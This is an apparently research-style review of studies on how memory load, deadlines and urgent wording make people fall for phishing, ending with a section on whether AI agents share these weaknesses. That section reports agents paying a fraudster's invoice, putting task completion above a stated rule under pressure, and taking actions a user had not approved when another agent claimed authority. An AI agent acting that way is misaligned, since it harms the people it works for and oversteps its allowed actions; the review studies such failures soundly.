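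The test was weaker than the sample size suggests, even for detecting a general shift. Each time limit applied to only 50 to 56 people, and Raywood-Burke analysed each email separately. When about half of a group responds, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is nearly 20 percentage points. Pooling the 30 emails would have given a much more precise estimate.

The time people choose to spend on an email can differ from the time they have. *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time* (Rajagulasingam and Taylor, 2021) gave 122 students up to 14 seconds to view each of 16 phishing and 16 genuine emails, and encouraged them to move quickly. Students who looked for longer tended to do better on both kinds of email, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.29. But the average viewing time was 7.4 seconds, so most students did not use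 all the time they had. Everyone had the same limit, so the study did not test the limit's effect, and more conscientious students may have both looked for longer and answered better.

The scoring makes even this modest correlation hard to interpret. Seeking more information counted as correct for both phishing and genuine emails, as it did in the study by Kleitman and colleagues that the emails came from, so students who took longer could have scored better by asking for more information about everything. The ratings are also hard to interpret. The paper defines them as the perceived likelihood that an email was phishing, and they averaged 65% for phishing emails and 66% for genuine ones. By that definition, the students could not tell the two apart, and slower students were more suspicious of both. The analysis makes sense only if the researchers reversed the scale for genuine emails.

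A comparison with the original study is more interesting, because Kleitman and colleagues did not put their students under time pressure:

| What students chose | No time pressure (Kleitman and colleagues) | 14-second limit (Rajagulasingam and Taylor) |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing: trash | 66% | 56% |
| Phishing: seek more information | 8% | 25% |
| Phishing: keep | 26% | 16% |
| Genuine: trash | 22% | 19% |
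| Genuine: seek more information | 7% | 32% |
| Genuine: keep | 71% | 49% |

If only trashing an email counts as flagging it, d′ is about 1.2 without the limit and 1.0 with it. Requests for more information differed more: they were about three times as common with the limit as without it for phishing emails, and more than four times as common for genuine ones. Hurried people may put off a decision when they can, which most experiments don't allow. The limit may not be the reason for these differences, though. The two groups came from different studies, and Rajagulasingam and Taylor left out eight of the emails because pilot participants had trouble reading longer ones in the time.

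The laboratory evidence that a short deadline makes people worse at judging messages is fairly good. It comes from several research groups, and sensitivity fell in the one experiment that measured it. None of these experiments imposed a deadline on employees reading their own email. Zhuo and colleagues came closest with their fuller inboxes, but these combine haste with cognitive load.

### Urgent wording

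Raywood-Burke's thesis includes two further experiments with the same 30 emails and no time limit. The emails covered five topics. For each topic, one version used no persuasion technique and another called for a reply within a limited time, while the rest used authority, scarcity or a combination. The first experiment had 255 participants and the second 271. The table gives the share of people who chose to respond to the plain version and then to the urgent one:

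| Topic | First experiment, no limit | Second experiment, no limit | Last experiment, time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | 57% → 85% | 51% → 78% | 55% → 79% |
| Conference invitation | 22% → 34% | 24% → 38% | 30% → 40% |
| Invoice | 86% → 93% | 83% → 88% | 75% → 89% |
| Loss of account access | 46% → 52% | 37% → 41% | 40% → 43% |
| Survey | 44% → 25% | 47% → 25% | 44% → 32% |

Urgency raised the response rate by between 5 and 8 percentage points on average, but the effect varied by email. The urgent version of the personal finance email, which warned of lost leave or pay, drew many more responses than the plain one, while the urgent survey drew far fewer than the plain survey. *Maladaptive Behaviour in Phishing Susceptibility* (Raywood-Burke, Jones and Morgan, 2023) reports the second experiment separately and applies a very strict correction for the number of tests, after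 which only these two differences remain significant.

This is probably because a deadline suits some requests better than others. Payroll errors need correcting before payday, but hardly anyone needs a survey back by tonight. The genuineness ratings in the second experiment fit this explanation. The average rose from 59% for the plain finance email to 72% for the urgent one, but fell from 67% to 51% for the survey. Like the teacher with his pension email, these readers had as long as they wanted. The urgent wording seems to have changed how believable they found the story, which it could do without making anyone feel rushed.

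However, there was only one email for each combination of topic and technique, so some other phrase in the urgent survey email may have put people off. Repeating the experiment with new participants shows that people reliably dislike that email, but not that they dislike urgent surveys in general. To test that, researchers would need many survey emails, each with and without the same urgent sentence.

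Response rates for the emails that combined techniques varied widely between experiments, which is a further reason for caution. In the first experiment, 93% of participants responded to the survey that used both authority and urgency, compared with 41% in the second. Raywood-Burke attributes differences of this kind to the extra question about genuineness in the second experiment, which could have made people more suspicious. But the last experiment included the same question, and 84% responded, so something else must have changed, possibly the email itself or the labelling of the results.

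Urgent wording might do more harm to readers who really are short of time. *Persuasion under pressure* (Auton and Sturman, 2025) examines how persuasion principles and time constraints affect susceptibility to phishing emails. In Raywood-Burke's last experiment, urgency made about as much difference under time limits as it had without them. None of the five emails that relied on urgency alone had significantly different response rates at different limits. With groups of about fifty, though, these results rule out only a large interaction between urgency and time limits.

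Raywood-Burke's participants had no right or wrong answers to give, because the text fitted a genuine email as well as a fraudulent one. Tornblad, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) included clues that distinguished the two in *Unrealistic Promises and Urgent Wording Differently Affect Suspicion of Phishing and Legitimate Emails*. They showed 24 emails to students playing the part of "Casey Smith". Half were phishing emails, with suspicious web addresses and no personal details. Half of the phishing emails and half of the legitimate ones demanded a response within 48 hours or less. The researchers analysed 353 of the original 767 students and excluded the rest, mostly for incomplete answers or for taking too little or too much time.

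Tornblad and colleagues expected urgency to make students more suspicious of phishing emails. It made no significant difference to them, but it did make students more suspicious of legitimate emails. They split the sample in half at random and found the same pattern in both halves. (For phishing emails in the second half, the paper gives a p-value of .056, which looks like a near miss. The test statistic beside it corresponds to about .66, so a digit has probably gone missing.)

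The urgent wording in this experiment made students no more likely to fall for phishing, but it lowered their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell phishing from legitimate emails. They mistook more legitimate emails for phishing, including those from senders with real deadlines, without catching more phishing. An earlier study by Parsons and colleagues, described in Raywood-Burke's review, also found that people were worse at telling phishing from genuine emails when the emails contained urgency cues.

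However, the students in Tornblad's experiment were close to guessing. They labeled 37% of phishing emails and 33% of legitimate emails as phishing, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. Each combination of features again appeared in only one email. Both halves of the students saw the same emails, so splitting them guards against an unusual group of students but not against unusual emails.

Interviews and surveys also give mixed results. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the United States to rate spear-phishing emails that a language model had written about their own jobs. Participants then explained why the most convincing emails worked and the least convincing ones failed. In 82 comments about urgency or pressure, participants treated it as making the message more credible 43 times and more suspicious 39 times. One participant said a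 48-hour deadline "got me thinking". Another wrote, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?"

The even split is partly due to the questions, since Francia and colleagues asked each person for as many reasons against a message as for it. But the questions did not force an even split, as comments about the communication channel were 94% negative and comments about rewards were 76% positive. A more serious limit is that people can comment only on what they notice. If urgent wording rushed some readers into missing a warning sign, they would be unlikely to mention it. Participants also knew that every email was simulated phishing, which made them more inclined to see a deadline as suspicious.

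Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, found a much stronger association outside email phishing. They surveyed people connected with a university, 37 of whom had seen a suspicious job or internship offer in the past year. Four of the 11 who encountered an urgency cue had paid the scammer, compared with none of the other 26 (p = .005).

That comparison depends on four people in a self-selected sample, and the number of payers is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Anagha and colleagues say that 16 of the 37 paid. If the other 12 payers had all encountered scams without an urgency cue, the payment rate would be 46% without the cue and 36% with it, reversing the result. People who lost money may also remember more pressure than those who didn't. The survey gives a reason to study urgency in job scams, but little evidence of its effect.

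### Why clicks on urgent emails don't isolate urgency

Security teams often have data from thousands of employees showing that urgent emails get more clicks, but urgency may not explain all of the extra clicks. Urgent phishing emails usually differ from calm ones in other ways. They may claim to come from a senior manager or concern the reader's pay. Scenarios that suit a deadline are often ones people would care about anyway.

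Comparing emails that differ in both topic and urgency can be misleading. If a company sent half of its staff the urgent personal finance email and the other half the plain conference invitation, the response rates in Raywood-Burke's second experiment suggest that 78% would respond to the first and 24% to the second. The company might conclude that urgency adds 53 points. But urgency added 26 points within the finance topic and 14 within the conference topic, and the rest of the gap comes from the topic. If the company had instead compared the urgent survey with the plain invoice, it would have found response rates of 25% and 83%, and might have concluded that urgency protects people.

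Testing more employees doesn't solve this. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018) analysed the responses of about 62,000 employees of a British public organisation to simulated phishing emails, which they classified afterwards by whether the emails used authority and urgency. Raywood-Burke's review reports that urgent emails drew more responses. But the comparison is between emails, so its strength depends on how many different emails the organisation sent. If it sent ten, another 62,000 recipients would make the response rate for each email more precise, but wouldn't show which of the many differences between the emails caused the rates to differ.

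Choosing the emails in advance helps isolate the effect of urgency only if the versions are otherwise the same. De Bona and Paci (2020) sent phishing emails to 191 employees of an Italian company and found that the urgent version was more effective than both a version using authority and a control. The urgent email threatened to block the recipient's account unless they changed their password. Employees may have reacted to the threat of losing access, and might have reacted the same way if the deadline had been a month away.

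A field experiment by Marett and Wright (2009) came much closer to isolating the effect of urgency. They gave 224 American business students a password for course software and had them sign an agreement not to disclose it. Eight weeks later, a fictitious IT employee emailed the students to ask for the password, supposedly to recover lost data. The researchers varied several features of this request, including whether it called for an immediate response. According to Raywood-Burke's review, calling for an immediate response made a reply 3.19 times as likely.

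The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio. If 20% of students would have replied to the plain request, multiplying the odds by 3.19 gives a reply rate of about 44%. That is still a large effect, and it occurred in real inboxes among people who were not expecting a test. But it applies to a single request, and haste is believable in a data recovery.

All ten papers in Raywood-Burke's review found that subjective time pressure harms security behaviour, and eight of them concern urgent wording. This agreement doesn't show how often the effect appears, because the review began with 18 relevant papers and kept only those that demonstrated a clear relationship. Most of the other eight were excluded because their designs could not separate urgency from something else, rather than because they found no effect. The ten papers also draw on only eight datasets. For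 example, Marett and Wright's students appear in two of the papers.

Urgent wording can therefore increase compliance, sometimes by a lot, but the evidence does not show that it generally does. Much depends on whether the deadline makes sense for the request, and an implausible deadline can expose the attack.

### Feeling hurried

People tend to explain their mistakes by saying they felt hurried. Participants in Zhuo and colleagues' larger experiment, for example, blamed time pressure. Feeling hurried is also the hardest of the three to test, because an experimenter can start a countdown or add a sentence to an email but can influence a feeling only indirectly.

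Trang and Nastjuk (2021) tested whether time pressure leads people to break security policy by causing stress. In their experiment, which Raywood-Burke describes, 229 people played employees answering emails with requests that would break the company's security policy. Some were told the task would take ten minutes but were given only six. This raised their reported stress about time, and people who reported more stress were more likely to break the policy. Threatening to punish violations weakened this link somewhat.

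The first step in that chain is experimental, because the researchers controlled the deadline, but the second is only a correlation. People who struggle with emails will feel more stressed by a deadline and also make more mistakes, even if the stress doesn't cause the mistakes. A correlation between feeling hurried and judging the scenarios badly would be open to the same objection in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. Their study confirmed that the time limit made people feel hurried but did not examine whether this feeling explained the loss of sensitivity.

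Some gambling research suggests that feeling short of time can matter by itself. DeDonno and Demaree (2008) had people play the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players learn by experience which decks lose money. Raywood-Burke reports that those told they would not have enough time to learn the game played worse. A study of a creative word task (Stein, 2016) found no significant effect of perceived time pressure, though it had few participants. Neither task closely resembles judging an email, where a few seconds spent checking the sender's address may be enough to reveal the fraud.

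Raywood-Burke found that questionnaires about how hurried people generally feel had only a limited ability to predict safe security practices. Being rushed at a particular moment could still have an effect, since someone who always feels busy may have learned to cope with it. But no phishing experiment described here changed how hurried people felt while keeping both the message and the available time the same. It is plausible that deadlines lead to mistakes by making people feel hurried, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of deadlines themselves.

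## Why load and haste make people easier to deceive

Experiments show that a memory task or a deadline can make people worse at judging emails, but they don't show why. A busy reader might notice only a message's superficial features, forget to check it, believe it before any doubt arises, or decide on too little evidence. Psychologists have a theory for each of these possibilities, developed mostly to explain something other than phishing.

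### Shallow processing

Dual-process theories distinguish quick, fairly automatic thinking from slow, deliberate reasoning. Phishing researchers often use one such theory, the heuristic-systematic model. Heuristic processing means relying on rules of thumb, such as trusting a message with a familiar logo, and systematic processing means weighing the message's content. *Judging fast and slow* describes a version in which people rely more on heuristic processing as their capacity or motivation to think decreases, rather than simply switching between the two.

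The argument about phishing also assumes that attackers can easily copy the features people look for when they rely on rules of thumb, and that readers need spare attention to find the signs of fraud. If both assumptions hold, people under load or in a hurry should treat a flawed imitation much like a genuine message.

Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017), in *Press accept to update now*, tested this with pop-up messages. They asked 87 students to memorise strings of nine letters and digits. On nine of the 36 trials, a software-update message appeared just before the students could write the string down, and they had to accept or decline it. Some messages looked genuine, some imitated a real company but had a spelling mistake and a wrong web address, and some named no source. All of them called for urgent action. Afterwards, the students judged the same messages again with no memory task and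 no time limit, and explained their choices. They accepted the following shares:

| Message | During the memory task | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 66% | 72% |
| Flawed imitation | 63% | 55% |
| No source named | 56% | 27% |

During the memory task, the students accepted flawed imitations about as often as genuine messages, as the argument predicts. But they accepted 63% of the imitations during the task and still accepted 55% when they had as long as they liked, a difference that was not significant. Spare attention made a large difference only for messages that named no source. The students hesitated a little over these even during the memory task, looking at them for 6.0 seconds on average, compared with 5.5 for genuine ones.

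We can estimate d′ from the group's averages by counting a declined message as flagged. For unsourced against genuine messages, it is about 0.3 during the memory task and 1.2 afterwards. The students were worse at telling the two apart during the task, but load may not have caused all of the difference. They always made the unhurried judgements second, when they had already seen the messages, and having to give reasons probably made them think harder.

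Readers may also focus on the wrong part of a message. Williams and colleagues report that in a 2011 survey of 325 students by Vishwanath and colleagues, those who attended to an email's source and spelling were less susceptible to phishing, while those who attended to urgency cues were more susceptible. Vishwanath's group argued that urgent wording uses up attention that readers need for signs of fraud. *Why do people get phished?*, a summary of the study, adds that urgency cues led people to process more information, not less. These readers were thinking about the message, but mainly about the threat in it. Montañez and colleagues describe a similar narrowing of attention under acute stress, in which someone might focus on an alarming text and miss the suspicious address above it.

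Vishwanath's model accounted for nearly half of the variation in susceptibility, far more than the hospital survey by Jalali and colleagues did. However, the students answered after the attack, and those who had replied to an urgent email may have remembered its urgency better than its other details. Their answers therefore can't establish that the wording drew attention away from the sender.

A more basic objection is that the two kinds of processing may only redescribe the mistakes. If our only evidence that someone read an email shallowly is that she fell for it, shallow reading doesn't explain why she fell for it. Researchers can answer this by measuring how people read separately from how well they judge. *The Geometry of Suspicion* reports that people's gaze ranged broadly and evenly over the email when they detected phishing, but was clustered when they missed a phishing email or flagged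 a legitimate one. "Shallow" can then be defined by where people look, whether or not they judge correctly. An experiment would still have to show that load or haste narrows people's gaze and that the narrowing accounts for their errors.

The theory has also made at least one prediction that failed. People tend to believe a statement more if they have come across it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. The theory implies that hurried people should rely more on shortcuts such as familiarity, but *Judging fast and slow* found that the effect did not increase under time pressure.

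### A goal that never comes to mind

Someone may know how to check a sender and have time to do it, but not think of it. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, developed a theory that could explain such lapses, though they tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players repeatedly set one goal aside to work on another. In their theory, goals are ordinary memories, and the most active one directs behaviour. Old goals fade gradually and keep competing with the current one, so people need a moment to make a new goal more active than the old ones. To return to a goal they have set aside, they need a cue they already associate with it.

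Most office workers read email to get something else done. For an accounts clerk, checking for fraud is a secondary goal, one she may not have thought about since her last training course. A fake invoice looks like the other eighty on her list, so it prompts her to pay it rather than check it for fraud. A heavier workload adds more goals that compete with checking.

A reminder should therefore help even if it tells people nothing new, and it should help most when nothing in the message is alarming. Lu and colleagues, who based their experiments on this theory, found both effects. Puzzle experiments also support the mechanism. *Interruption of the tower of London task* found that people took longer to retrieve a goal after a longer or more complex interruption. In *Contextual cues aid recovery from interruption* (2006), people did better if they had a moment to take in visual cues before the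 interruption, and worse if the cues had changed when they came back.

The best evidence against applying the theory to phishing is Slifkin's *Gone Phishing* (2024). In three experiments, participants classified emails as phishing or legitimate and periodically broke off to do another task. Slifkin varied the interruption's length, difficulty, and similarity to the email task. Interruptions slowed people down in all three experiments but did not make them less accurate. Eye tracking showed that they went back to parts of the email they had already viewed, which suggests that they had forgotten some of it and compensated by rereading.

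Defenders of the theory can reply that Slifkin's participants were unlikely to forget about checking, because it was the task they returned to. Forgetting should be a danger when checking is secondary, as it was for the temporary office workers in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments. But Lu and colleagues had also told their participants to look for phishing. If such instructions keep the goal active, forgetting it can't easily explain why memory load made those participants less accurate.

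Doing one's main task well may not always conflict with catching phishing. *The impact of attention and task performance on antiphishing performance* (2025) found that, at intermediate levels of task performance, the relationship between the two changed from negative to positive as people paid more attention to phishing cues.

### Belief by default

Spinoza thought that understanding a claim includes believing it, and that rejecting it is a further step. This contradicted Descartes, who thought that people can understand a claim first and then decide whether to believe it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert sided with Spinoza and added that rejecting a claim takes effort. If he is right, distracted people should go on believing claims they would otherwise have rejected.

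Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone reported three experiments on how distraction and time pressure affect belief in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). In one, participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other less serious. Half of the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers below the text. According to the essay collection Read the Sequences, undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse and 6.03 years when they made it seem less serious. Distracted participants recommended nearly twice as long in the first case as in the second. In another experiment, time pressure also led people to believe false information about a student.

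Drawing on Gilbert's work, Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others by default, and that it doesn't occur to them that someone might be lying until something triggers suspicion, such as an apparent motive to deceive. He considers this default useful, because most people are honest most of the time and communication depends on trust. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, similarly describes a "cognitive shift" from trying to understand an email to investigating it, a shift that requires some initial suspicion.

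Load could keep readers from noticing the trigger or acting on it. They would then accept more phishing emails, but also more genuine emails they would otherwise have doubted. In signal-detection terms, their criterion for judging an email to be phishing would rise.

Attempts to repeat Gilbert's findings have had mixed results. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, played the crime reports to 74 students, with one speaker reading the true statements and another the false ones. Half of the students also counted forms of the French verb *avoir*. The false statements influenced both groups to about the same extent, by 0.48 standard deviations with the counting task and 0.57 without it. In a second experiment, with 43 students, they followed Gilbert's written version closely and again found that distraction made no significant difference.

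The digit task in the second experiment may not have distracted students as intended, which weakens the evidence. Students assigned the task responded correctly on only 18% of its trials, although pressing one of the two keys at random would have given about 50%, so they probably left most trials unanswered.

Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated another of Gilbert's experiments in *Plausibility matters* and found no bias towards belief when statements were implausible. People seemed to encode those statements as false from the start. The Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?* gives the example "soft soap is edible", which people easily reject even when distracted. But attackers try to write plausible emails, so this exception won't protect many readers.

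Street and Kingstone (2017), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, propose instead that people under load are undecided and, when forced to answer, make an informed guess from the context. The bias towards belief disappeared when participants could say they were unsure. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* also fits indecision better than automatic belief. Reading a fact-check under load did not reduce people's belief in the false claim, but they believed it no more than people who had never seen it. If reading the claim had made them believe it, and load had stopped them from rejecting it, their belief should have been higher.

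Newer evidence supports Gilbert's view. In the three experiments in *Illusory implications*, coming across a statement in passing changed how true people thought its implications were. One such statement was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which implies that the race continued during the world wars. Ratings rose or fell depending on what the statement implied, so familiarity alone can't explain the change, and guessing from context doesn't obviously explain it either.

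Levine's theory does not depend on load increasing the bias, so Pantazi's results do not refute it. But a default that is equally strong in calm and busy readers would explain why people fall for phishing, but not why they do so more often when busy. Explaining that requires evidence that load makes people miss triggers.

### Gathering evidence up to a threshold

Evidence-accumulation models describe a judgement as a running total of evidence. Each piece of evidence moves the total towards one of two thresholds, "phishing" or "genuine", and the person answers when the total reaches either one.

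The standard version, the drift-diffusion model, has three main quantities. The quality of the evidence, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards the correct threshold. The threshold separation, a, is the distance between the two thresholds, so a larger a means that the judge waits for more evidence. The noise, s, is the random variation in the total along the way. If the total starts midway between the thresholds, then

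P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) · tanh(av/2s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. The units of time are arbitrary, and the formula leaves out anything other than weighing evidence, such as moving the mouse. With s = 1, halving v or a has these effects:

| Judge | v | a | Correct | Mean decision time |
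|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Poorer evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Less evidence required | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

Load plausibly lowers v, because a distracted reader learns less from each glance. Haste plausibly lowers a, because a hurried reader decides on less evidence. Accuracy falls to 73% in both cases, so an experimenter would need decision times to tell them apart. The distracted reader takes slightly longer than before, while the hurried reader takes less than a third as long.

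Signal detection measures would not distinguish the two cases either. In both, d′ falls from about 2.4 to 1.2 and c stays at zero, because the judge misses more phishing emails and also flags more genuine ones. Requiring less evidence overall is therefore different from becoming more trusting. In this model, a more trusting judge starts closer to the "genuine" threshold, which is one way to represent belief by default. If the original judge's starting point moves a quarter of the way from the middle to that threshold, she flags 79% of phishing emails and 6% of genuine ones. Her d′ barely changes, but c rises to 0.35.

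Judges can also compensate for poor evidence by waiting for more of it. With v at 0.5, doubling a to 4 brings accuracy back to 88%, but the decision takes four times as long as it did originally. Slifkin's participants, who became slower but no less accurate, may have done something similar when they reread the emails. A deadline would have prevented this. Halving both v and a lowers accuracy to 62%, so load and haste together should reduce accuracy more than either alone.

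Evidence in an email doesn't arrive in a steady stream, although the formulas assume it does. A wrong address can reveal a phishing email at once, and a reader who never looks at the address may gain little by rereading the text. The formulas also assume that v is the same for every email, which implies that right and wrong answers take equally long on average. But Conway and colleagues' participants took longer over their wrong answers.

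Modellers deal with the second problem by letting v vary between emails. Mistakes then come mostly from emails with poor evidence, which also take longer to judge. This is reasonable, as some emails are harder than others, but every quantity that can vary makes the model easier to fit to any results. Total response times are also an insensitive test. In *Revealing the Hidden Effects of Phishing Emails* (2023), participants took an average of 9.6 seconds to sort phishing emails and 9.3 seconds to sort others, not a significant difference. The trusting judge above would take about a third longer to weigh the evidence in phishing emails, but that difference would be hard to detect if participants spent most of the nine seconds reading the text.

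### Comparing the explanations with the findings

In Conway and colleagues' study, a memory task made people worse at judging phishing emails but better at judging genuine ones. This fits the idea that people believe what they read by default, and also the idea that their judgements start closer to "genuine". Shallow processing fits less well, because a reader who takes in less of each email should misjudge more emails of both kinds. It fits better with Williams and colleagues' finding that students accepted flawed imitations during a memory task.

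The most natural explanation for why a reminder helped in Lu and colleagues' second experiment is that people had forgotten the goal, though the reminder could also have worked as one of Levine's triggers for suspicion. Either idea could explain why people in Zhuo and colleagues' experiments did not click more when their inboxes were fuller, even though they read each email faster. If few participants thought of phishing under low workload, despite knowing the warning signs, extra work could not have reduced their vigilance much.

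Lyu and colleagues' time limit lowered sensitivity, which is consistent with people requiring less evidence before they decide. But the limit was generous, and the countdown may have distracted them. In the accumulation model, reducing either the rate at which evidence accumulates (v) or the amount required for a decision (a) by about a third would produce a drop as large as the one in the study. Lowering a would roughly halve decision times, while lowering v would hardly change them. The hurried group's answering times could therefore show whether haste caused the drop.

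In Rajagulasingam and Taylor's study, students with a 14-second limit asked for more information about far more emails than Kleitman's unhurried students did. This is consistent with Street and Kingstone's view that people under pressure are undecided. An accumulation model with only two thresholds does not allow for requests for more information.

None of the explanations accounts for the results on gains and losses. The harm from Lyu and colleagues' time limit came in scenarios that threatened a loss. If hurried people were simply settling for less evidence, they should have lost the most sensitivity to offers of easy money, where Lyu and colleagues thought the evidence was clearest. In the reminder study, however, messages promising a gain were the harder ones to detect, according to its co-author in Lawson.

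A shortage of attention also makes it hard to explain the effects of urgent wording. In Tornblad and colleagues' experiment, people missed urgent phishing emails about as often as other ones. They should have missed more if urgency drew attention away from signs of fraud, as Vishwanath's group argued, and fewer if it triggered suspicion. A shortage of attention also doesn't explain why urgency drew more responses to Raywood-Burke's email about pay but fewer to the survey.

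The explanations also leave open why remembering digits made people worse at judging emails while steering trains did no measurable harm. The amount of extra work may matter less than how much it overlaps with reading. Montañez and colleagues describe a study of typists who could copy a written text accurately while repeating a spoken message aloud. When they had to type the spoken message and read the written one aloud, they did far worse at both tasks. They had as much to do in both cases, but in the second, each task required them to convert between sound and writing.

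## What would count as the same weakness in a machine

The explanations for human errors refer to gaze, working memory and forgotten goals. An AI agent has no gaze, and the text in its context window doesn't fade as a memory does. But it can send money to a fraudster, as a busy clerk might. Whether the agent and the clerk share a weakness depends on whether that means making the same mistake, being more likely to make it under the same conditions, or being affected by those conditions for the same reason.

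### Outcome, pattern and cause

Suppose an accounts clerk at a furniture maker gets an email that seems to come from the company's timber supplier. It asks her to send £4,800 to a new bank account before noon. The sender's address has one wrong letter, and company rules require a phone call to the supplier before anyone pays into a new account. She pays without calling. An AI agent with the same job and rules, and a tool for arranging such calls, gets the same email and also pays. The outcome is the same, but a single incident can't establish that the clerk and the agent have the same weakness.

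Two judges show the same pattern if their errors rise and fall with the same conditions. They have the same cause if those conditions lead to errors for the same reason. Here are some invented payment rates for the clerk and two agents over many such emails:

| | Quiet day | Busy day | Busy day, phishing reminder | Busy day, sender addresses guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
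| Agent A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Agent B | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

The clerk, Agent A and Agent B all pay equally often on an ordinary busy day. Agent A pays at the same rate on quiet days, unlike the clerk. Agent B matches the clerk on both quiet and busy days, but for a different reason. The clerk always has the sender's address in front of her but forgets to look at it when she is busy, so a reminder helps. On busy days, Agent B's software cuts emails down to their body text to fit more of them into the context window, so the model never receives the address. A reminder therefore doesn't help Agent B, but restoring the address fixes the problem.

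The last two columns also describe behaviour, so researchers can learn about causes without looking inside a model, as long as they vary something that would affect behaviour differently depending on which explanation is correct.

They can also compare errors email by email. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares people with image-recognition networks, tests whether two judges agree more often than chance predicts. Suppose the clerk and an agent each misjudge 10 of the same 100 emails. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 82 emails (81 that both get right and one that both get wrong). If they share nine of their ten errors, they agree on 98, 89% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If they share only one, they agree on 82, as chance predicts, even though each is still 90% accurate.

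Memory research offers an example of similar patterns with different causes. People who study a list of words tend to remember the first and last ones best, and language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found that the beginning and end already had the most influence on a model's output before any training. In these models, each word can draw only on itself and earlier words, so the first words affect the output by the most routes, and the last word has a direct route. A common explanation for why people remember the first words of a list is that they rehearse them, which is a very different mechanism.

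However, the causes may overlap if we describe them more broadly. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small models from scratch on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Models trained to recall whole lists favoured early items, models trained to recall only the last few favoured late ones, and GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed the human-like curve. Some psychologists similarly explain people's memory for recent items as an adaptation to a world where recent information is more likely to be useful. People and models could therefore have similar curves partly because they face similar demands, even though they meet them by different means. Anyone who claims that two weaknesses have the same cause has to specify how broadly they are describing it.

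Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, instead divide likeness into three grades. The lowest requires matching outputs for the same inputs, which covers both the same outcome and the same pattern. The middle grade requires similar features in the process, such as revising failed attempts. The highest requires the same step-by-step procedure running on the same basic operations, which they consider too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a language model.

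They place Centaur no higher than the lowest grade. Binz and colleagues made it by training an existing language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, but it often still fits those choices when researchers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, so it can't be using the instructions as people do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that general-purpose models can fit people's choices about as well with fairly simple prompts. An agent whose errors matched those of office workers across a large set of phishing emails would be an impressive predictor, but its errors might still have different causes.

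### Five explanations for one payment

Suppose another agent receives the timber email with the misspelt address left in, and pays. Its context window also contains sixty other emails and the rule about new accounts, and its reasoning budget is small. At least five explanations are possible.

The agent may have a capacity limit, so that it fails to use the wrong letter and the rule, even though both are in its context window, because there is too much other material. Failing to mention a warning sign isn't enough to show such a limit. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models written radiology cases that included a lung nodule and a more dangerous problem. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, the models reported the other problem in only 8% to 53% of cases, compared with nearly all cases when asked for every significant finding. This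 resembles the way people overlook things while concentrating on a task, but Shin thinks the mechanism is probably different and suggests that the instruction narrows what the models report, rather than exhausting a limited supply of attention.

Another possibility is that the agent did too little reasoning before it acted. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation more or fewer times before answering. In one test, someone putting glow sticks in mason jars needed larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", only after more.

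Under learned imitation, the agent would respond to urgency as people in its training text do, for example by hurrying to pay when someone mentions a deadline. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) calls a broader version of this idea the "extrapolation explanation" and proposes having other language models forecast an experiment's result from the text they have read. If the forecast is right, the experiment can't distinguish a model that has the condition under study from one that reproduces what the literature describes. Imitation could also make an agent more suspicious, because training text contains many warnings about urgent emails.

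In a goal trade-off, the agent can state the rule correctly when asked, but puts finishing the task ahead of following it. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, created such conflicts, for example by banning flights and then requesting a trip that needed a flight to meet its deadline. They distinguish urgent wording from a situation where the agent can't finish the task within the rules. The timber email would create that situation if nobody at the merchant's office answered the phone before noon.

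Finally, the check may be absent. If the agent never verifies new bank details, it would have complied with a calm request too. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, found this pattern with a claim of authority instead of a deadline. A small model requested an action its user had not approved in all 60 cases where another agent claimed authority, and in all 60 where that agent made no such claim. The claim can't have caused the failures, since they were just as frequent without it. But because the failure rate was already 100%, the experiment couldn't show whether such a claim would sway an agent that sometimes checks.

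Each explanation suggests a simple test on the timber email:

| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Capacity limit | If a researcher removes the other sixty emails, the agent should stop paying. |
| Cut-short computation | If the sixty emails stay but the reasoning budget increases, the agent should stop paying. |
| Learned imitation | If an equally tight deadline replaces "before noon" in wording that people rarely use, the agent should pay less often. |
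| Goal trade-off | If the instructions count an invoice held for checking as finished work, the agent should stop paying. |
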